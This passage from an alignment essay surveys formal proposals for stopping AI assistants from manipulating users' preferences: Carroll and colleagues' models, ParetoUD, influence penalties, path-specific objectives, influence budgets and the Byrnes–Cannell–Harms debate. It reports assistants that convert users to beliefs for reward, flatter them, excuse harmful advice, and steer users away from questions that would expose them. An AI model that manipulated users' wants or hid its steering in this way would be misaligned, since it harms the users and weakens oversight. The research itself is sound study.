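is the probability that action *a*, taken in world state *s* with the person in state θ, leads to *s*′ and θ′. The reward for that step according to a person in state θ is *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′). If no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and someone has to choose whose evaluation counts.

In their smallest example, an assistant can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him the theories every day scores worse than doing nothing by his original ratings and better by his ratings as a believer.

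| Who rates every day | One day | Two days | Three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 |
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +200 | +300 |

An assistant that follows Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone. One that follows his current preferences converts him if it plans at least three days ahead, and one that follows his final preferences converts him even if it plans only one day ahead.

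The boiler assistant goes by current preferences, since each evening's score comes from the tenant as they are that evening. MAKE CONTENT therefore incurs only 3 points of distress. Carroll and colleagues classify recommender systems trained on long-run clicks the same way. They think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate replies after reading them, is closer to using final preferences, and that this helps explain why chatbots flatter users.

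They also prove a general result for cases with two cognitive states, where the assistant can move the person from the first to the second but not back. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an assistant that maximises current preferences will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Planning less far ahead does not solve the problem, because some influence raises reward immediately and does harm later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so only an assistant that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

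Optimising for a person's initial preferences can trap him in them, although they look like the safest choice. Hibbard's repaired machine uses something similar when it asks people as they are today to rate the future. If Bob had started as a believer, the assistant would keep him one, and would try to convert him again if he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose reward comes from a client's initial preferences. If the client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

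An assistant that is scored by the user's initial preferences can also be rewarded for changing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. The assistant motivates him to become one. He then hates it, with a reward of −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still optimising for his original ambition, which he no longer has.

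The model alone can't show which preferences deserve priority, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. Suppose the −100 is a patient's rating of painful physiotherapy and the +100 is the same patient's rating once the exercises have begun to work. Most people would want the assistant to persist, although the mathematics is the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right objective.

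### Giving every version of the person a veto

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One considers only the next step. Another relies on a privileged set of preferences, such as those the person would have if they were better informed, so someone must decide what those preferences are. Two others evaluate the assistant's actions by the preferences the person would have developed if the assistant had done nothing, and the second of these also forbids the assistant to change how the person's preferences develop. Under that rule, a therapist could never help a client to change more than the client would have changed alone.

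Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence if every version of the person would accept it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

*EU*_θ(π) ≥ *EU*_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ

where *EU*_θ is the total reward that a person in state θ would expect. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that cannot be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

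This works well in the boiler case. The present tenant prefers HELP to inaction, and a tenant who wants nothing doesn't object to a repair, so HELP passes. MAKE CONTENT fails because the present tenant would presumably reject it. But the more persuasive the assistant is, the more versions of the tenant are reachable. If it could turn the tenant into someone who dreads visits from engineers, that hypothetical tenant could veto the repair, even if the assistant never made the change.

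The rule also blocks much ordinary help. A drinker who doesn't want to stop could veto treatment that they would be grateful for a year later. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

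### Charging the assistant for induced shifts

A penalty is less strict than a veto because a large enough benefit can outweigh it. In their 2022 work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how people's preferences would change under a recommender nobody has deployed yet. They then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", meaning changes they have some reason to trust. One candidate is no change at all, and another is the natural shift, which they approximate by simulating users who see random items.

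For each item a user chooses, the penalised recommender is rewarded separately for the item's value under the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed naturally. An item that appeals only because the recommender has changed the user's preferences therefore earns much less reward than one that would have appealed anyway.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users chose more predictably in some parts of the circle than in others. An ordinary recommender trained for long-term engagement moved most users' preferences to one spot on the circle.

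| Value of the chosen items under | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender was trained to increase the numbers in the last two rows, so the large gains there show that the training worked but not that the users were better off. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, or by about 14% when the recommenders trained on the neural network's imitation of the users. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often real recommenders manipulate people.

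The boiler assistant could have a similar penalty on top of the empowerment term. Let *N* be the number of the tenant's eight goals on which their wants differ from a baseline, and let κ be the charge for each. The assistant then maximises

−*D* + λ log₂*G* − κ*N*

Suppose the baseline is the tenant's initial wants, and only MAKE CONTENT changes them. With λ at 8 and κ at 3, HELP scores −1, SEDATE −2, MAKE CONTENT −3 and SOOTHE −24, so the assistant repairs the boiler. Adding a timetable to MAKE CONTENT no longer helps, because the tenant's initial wants are still gone.

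The result changes if the baseline is what would happen without the assistant. Like Elster's fox, a tenant left in a cold flat may give up some goals on their own. Suppose they would give up four of the eight. A repair preserves all eight, so HELP differs from the baseline on four goals, and the penalty counts preserving those four as interference. MAKE CONTENT removes all eight, so it also differs on four. Both actions receive the same penalty, and MAKE CONTENT stays 22 points ahead at any value of κ.

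Using initial wants avoids that problem but penalises honest advice. The assistant would lose 3 points if it told the tenant that their course is a scam and the tenant dropped the goal, so it would keep quiet unless the warning brought a larger benefit. The penalty for a dropped goal is the same whether the assistant told the truth or lied. Successful therapy would also incur a larger penalty than failed therapy, since therapy is meant to change what the client wants.

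### Removing the reason to influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a different approach, where the assistant is neither penalised nor rewarded for changing the user's preferences. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, because nobody should have to decide which beliefs an assistant ought to encourage, and a skilled persuader could do a lot of harm.

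Their method uses a diagram of cause and effect, in which an action can raise the assistant's reward by several routes, some of them through the delicate part, *Z*. To score an action *a*, the assistant calculates the reward it would get if the rest of the world responded to *a* while *Z* developed as it would have after some default action. The score therefore excludes any benefit that depends on changing *Z*.

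Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If it pushes the person in by accident, it takes the short path, because it responds to changes in the delicate part that have already happened. By the same logic, an assistant that had accidentally discouraged a tenant would adapt to the tenant's lower hopes without trying to restore them.

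In the boiler case, the developer would mark the tenant's wants as delicate. The assistant would then score MAKE CONTENT as though the tenant still wanted a warm flat, at about 6 points of distress a day, or 60 in all. The total for HELP is 25, so the assistant would no longer have an incentive to remove the tenant's wants. The total for SEDATE is still only 2, because sedation doesn't require changing the tenant's wants, so the developer would also have to keep the empowerment term.

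The developer must also choose carefully what to mark as delicate. A repair lowers measured distress only by changing how the tenant feels, so if the developer marked feelings as delicate along with wants, the assistant would get no credit for the repair. The default action also affects the score. If the default is to leave the tenant alone, and the tenant would then soon stop minding the cold, the assistant would score a repair as though they no longer minded and give it little credit.

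Under this scheme, the assistant can still give honest advice that is valuable because of what the tenant does next. Telling them that the landlord has a legal duty to repair the boiler would earn full credit, provided beliefs about the law are not marked as delicate. But the assistant would have no reason to help someone stop wanting cigarettes. It would earn nothing for weakening the craving, though it could gain by keeping cigarettes out of the house. The method removes the reward for the part of therapy that works by changing what people want, although it doesn't penalise therapy.

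Removing an assistant's incentive to change what a user wants doesn't always prevent the change. Farquhar and colleagues also trained simulated recommenders for users who grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Marking preferences as delicate slowed the change in users' tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Tastes still drifted, and even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it, and they know of no general way to prove that. An assistant might therefore narrow a tenant's interests simply by being good at suggesting things they already like.

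### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence is unavoidable and that designers should govern it rather than try to eliminate it. They review decades of research suggesting that people hold preferences in layers, from momentary urges through practical goals to identity and values, and partly construct them as they act and choose. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, so it would often recommend doing nothing.

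Their assistant maximises an estimate of the person's wellbeing, subject to five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of the person's preferences stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | The person at the end would not strongly wish it had gone otherwise |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to a baseline, both at each step and in total |
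| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind the person's preferences are not expected to grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the assistant is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

MAKE CONTENT would easily meet several of these conditions. A tenant who wants nothing has no inner conflict and will look back without regret. If the assistant argued honestly, the tenant may have no more false beliefs than before. Kanwal and Tran want empowerment to include the person's capacity to develop new preferences, which might count against MAKE CONTENT, but they give no formula for that capacity. Bounded influence is the only condition that clearly stops MAKE CONTENT, provided the limits are tight enough.

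The formula for bounded influence adds up the distance from the baseline at every step:

Σ Δθ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δθ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step *t*

Here Δθ(*t*) is how far the person's expected preferences are from the baseline at step *t*, *B* is the total budget, and δ is the limit at any one step. The distance counts again at every step, so lasting changes use the most budget. Over 100 days, a lasting shift of size 1 uses 100 units if it happens on day 1, but 10 if it happens on day 91. Therapy that permanently cured someone early on would therefore use more of the budget than manipulation near the end that caused a shift of the same size.

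Kanwal and Tran would relax the limits by choosing a suitable baseline. For an educational assistant, the baseline could be a human tutor, who is expected to change what students care about. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline may be wrong for someone with an addiction, because not changing their preferences could leave them with less agency. The condition on factual errors also treats honest information somewhat more favourably than a lie. But they do not specify the baselines, the limits or how to measure distance between preferences, and they report no experiments. Someone would still have to judge which influences are good before applying the mathematics.

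### Byrnes's case against a definition

A precise definition of manipulation would make many of these judgements unnecessary. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a 2026 forum post, Steven Byrnes argues that developers may have no definition they could safely give a capable AI.

Byrnes works on AI that would learn and want things in roughly the way a human brain does. He would like it to have human-like sympathy, a desire for others to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. He says sympathy alone would produce a ruthless AI that might maximise bliss by strapping everyone to tables "on heroin drips". So he would add a second motive, closer to pride in being a good person, which would make the AI respect people's preferences and follow social norms.

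Byrnes fears that sympathy would gradually override the second motive, because that motive depends on human judgement, which the AI can change. The AI might never break a norm, but its influence could slowly shift norms until people welcomed the heroin drips. To prevent this, he wants a definition of manipulation, or of a related idea such as empowerment, that would hold up even when a powerful optimiser looked for loopholes.

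He thinks the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's will is a starting point with no causes behind it. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. But Ahmed's wishes always have causes, including hunger, upbringing and conversations with friends. The better an AI can predict how each of these affects him, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was "really" his.

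Whether people call a conversation "counsel" or "manipulation" depends partly on whether they approve of the result. Byrnes notes that people who become good at influencing others rarely stop, and that they call it inspiration or leadership. He expects a capable AI to describe its own behaviour in equally flattering terms.

Byrnes considers several alternatives. Measuring the AI's overall impact does not separate good influence from bad, since true facts can change someone's life as much as lies. He finds it more promising to compare people's views with what they would conclude after ideal reflection, but he doesn't know how to train that motive into the kind of AI he studies, or whether ideal reflection has a definite result. He rejects an AI that informs people without caring what they end up wanting, because he wants AI to explain difficult discoveries and doubts that it could do so without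 caring whether people understood.

One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully while remaining indifferent to what they then conclude. This seems a good description of an honest adviser. It also fits the boiler case, where the assistant could explain the tenant's rights and let the tenant decide. The suggestion is less helpful when the choice of evidence matters, because an assistant could explain every argument for living with the cold before mentioning the landlord's duties.

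### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell argues that empowering people serves their long-term aims, whatever those aims are. Having more resources and options now helps almost anyone get what they want later, so an AI that protects those options need not know what people value. He accepts that this can conflict with short-term pleasures, and suggests using learned human values for those. When someone objected that an AI might brainwash a person into seeking power, Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people could gain resources for them more effectively by doing the work itself.

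Byrnes took Cannell to be suggesting that a capable AI would first learn what it means not to be manipulated itself, and would then apply that idea to people. He was sceptical. An AI that wants paperclips will resist manipulation simply because there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. People are often still working out what they want, and they object to manipulation partly because it interferes with that process. Such an AI would have no experience of working out what it wants.

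In the comments, Cannell said that this was not quite his view. He does expect powerful AI to develop a notion of its own empowerment, but agrees that this alone would produce a dangerous, sociopathic system. He also conceded that an AI that maximised people's empowerment might manipulate them if that were the best way to increase their long-term potential, much as parents sometimes manage their children. He considers this a trade-off that any method of alignment will face.

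Cannell's point about brainwashing shows that an empowering assistant would rarely need to change its user's wants, but it gives the assistant no reason to preserve them. The boiler assistant has a strong reason to change them when its objective also includes distress, because MAKE CONTENT still beats HELP.

### Harms's stopgap

Max Harms proposed in 2024 that an AI should compare a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalise any difference. He presented this as a stopgap, because he couldn't formally distinguish good influence from bad. He acknowledged that the penalty would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy with someone, if the discussion led them to values they would be glad to have.

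Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that his penalty covers only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there. It should not change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering, unless it is counteracting some other pressure on their values. Harms also described driving home and finding the road closed after an accident. He took a detour, but wanted to get home as much as before.

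Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection and edited the post. He still doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI a motive that depends on such an abstract distinction.

The distinction allows a lot of honest advice. An assistant could tell the tenant about tenancy law or a fraudulent course without penalty, because the tenant's underlying aims stay the same. Therapy is harder, because the assistant would be allowed to correct a client's false belief that everyone despises them, but not to help someone care less about status.

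But the distinction can also leave manipulation unpenalised. Most people want a warm flat for comfort and health. If the assistant convinced the tenant that the cold was good for them, it would change a belief and a plan but not the tenant's terminal values, so Harms's penalty would not apply. A separate rule against false beliefs, like Kanwal and Tran's, would cover that case but not a misleading selection of true facts.

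Another commenter described, with some uncertainty, a proposal from the theory team at ARC, an alignment research organisation. The AI considers every action it could take and the future person each would produce. It acts only if those future people, taken together, approve. An irresistible advertisement for paperclips would delight the version of a person who saw it but appal most of the others, so the AI would not show it. In Bob's case, this would stop the converted version from outvoting all the others. However, the outcome depends on how much weight each version gets. The commenter also doubts the method would work for extremely capable systems if it relied only on future humans.

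### What carries over to language models

Byrnes declines to comment on language models, but he does consider letting an AI learn what manipulation is from human judgement. He says this will probably look like the obvious solution to people who work on language models. They have a point, because a language model learns how people use the word "manipulation" from a huge number of examples and doesn't need a formula for it. Sharma and colleagues relied on this kind of learning when they had language models look for disempowerment in conversations with Claude.

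An imprecise concept can still settle clear cases. Whatever the truth about free will, forging a letter from the landlord is manipulation and quoting the tenancy agreement is not. Another commenter on Byrnes's post similarly argues that people could draw the line case by case and be satisfied with the results. They suggest telling an obedient AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. The reply was that an AI with other aims could steer the user away from questions that would expose it. The suggestion therefore depends on the AI putting this instruction above any other aim.

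Byrnes's argument is more worrying when a model's reward depends on the people it influences. He predicts a system that keeps manipulating people but describes it in kinder terms. Williams and colleagues' chatbots came close to this when they excused harmful advice as good for the user. Those models had presumably learned the ordinary meaning of manipulation from their training text, but that did not stop them once ratings rewarded the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues' finding that a preference model sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply supports the same concern.

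There is less support for Byrnes's claim that an AI will abandon the everyday concept of manipulation as it gets better at predicting people. He observes that people go on using ideas they know to be inaccurate, often without harm. For example, the moon seems to follow him at night, but he could still plot a course to it if he worked at NASA. He suspects that a capable AI would plan with its more accurate model of people and ignore the everyday concept. That is possible, but he supports it with an analogy and no experimental evidence.

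The slow change in norms that he fears could also happen with language models, through the training of new models. Once a model is trained, one user's change of heart doesn't alter the model's standard for manipulation, which gives the user some of the protection an uninfluenced judge would provide. But developers train new models on newer text and ratings, some of which come from people whom earlier assistants have influenced. If those people had learned to accept more steering, the next model would learn a more permissive standard. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping older judgements and collecting ratings from people who rarely use assistants, though such people may become harder to find.
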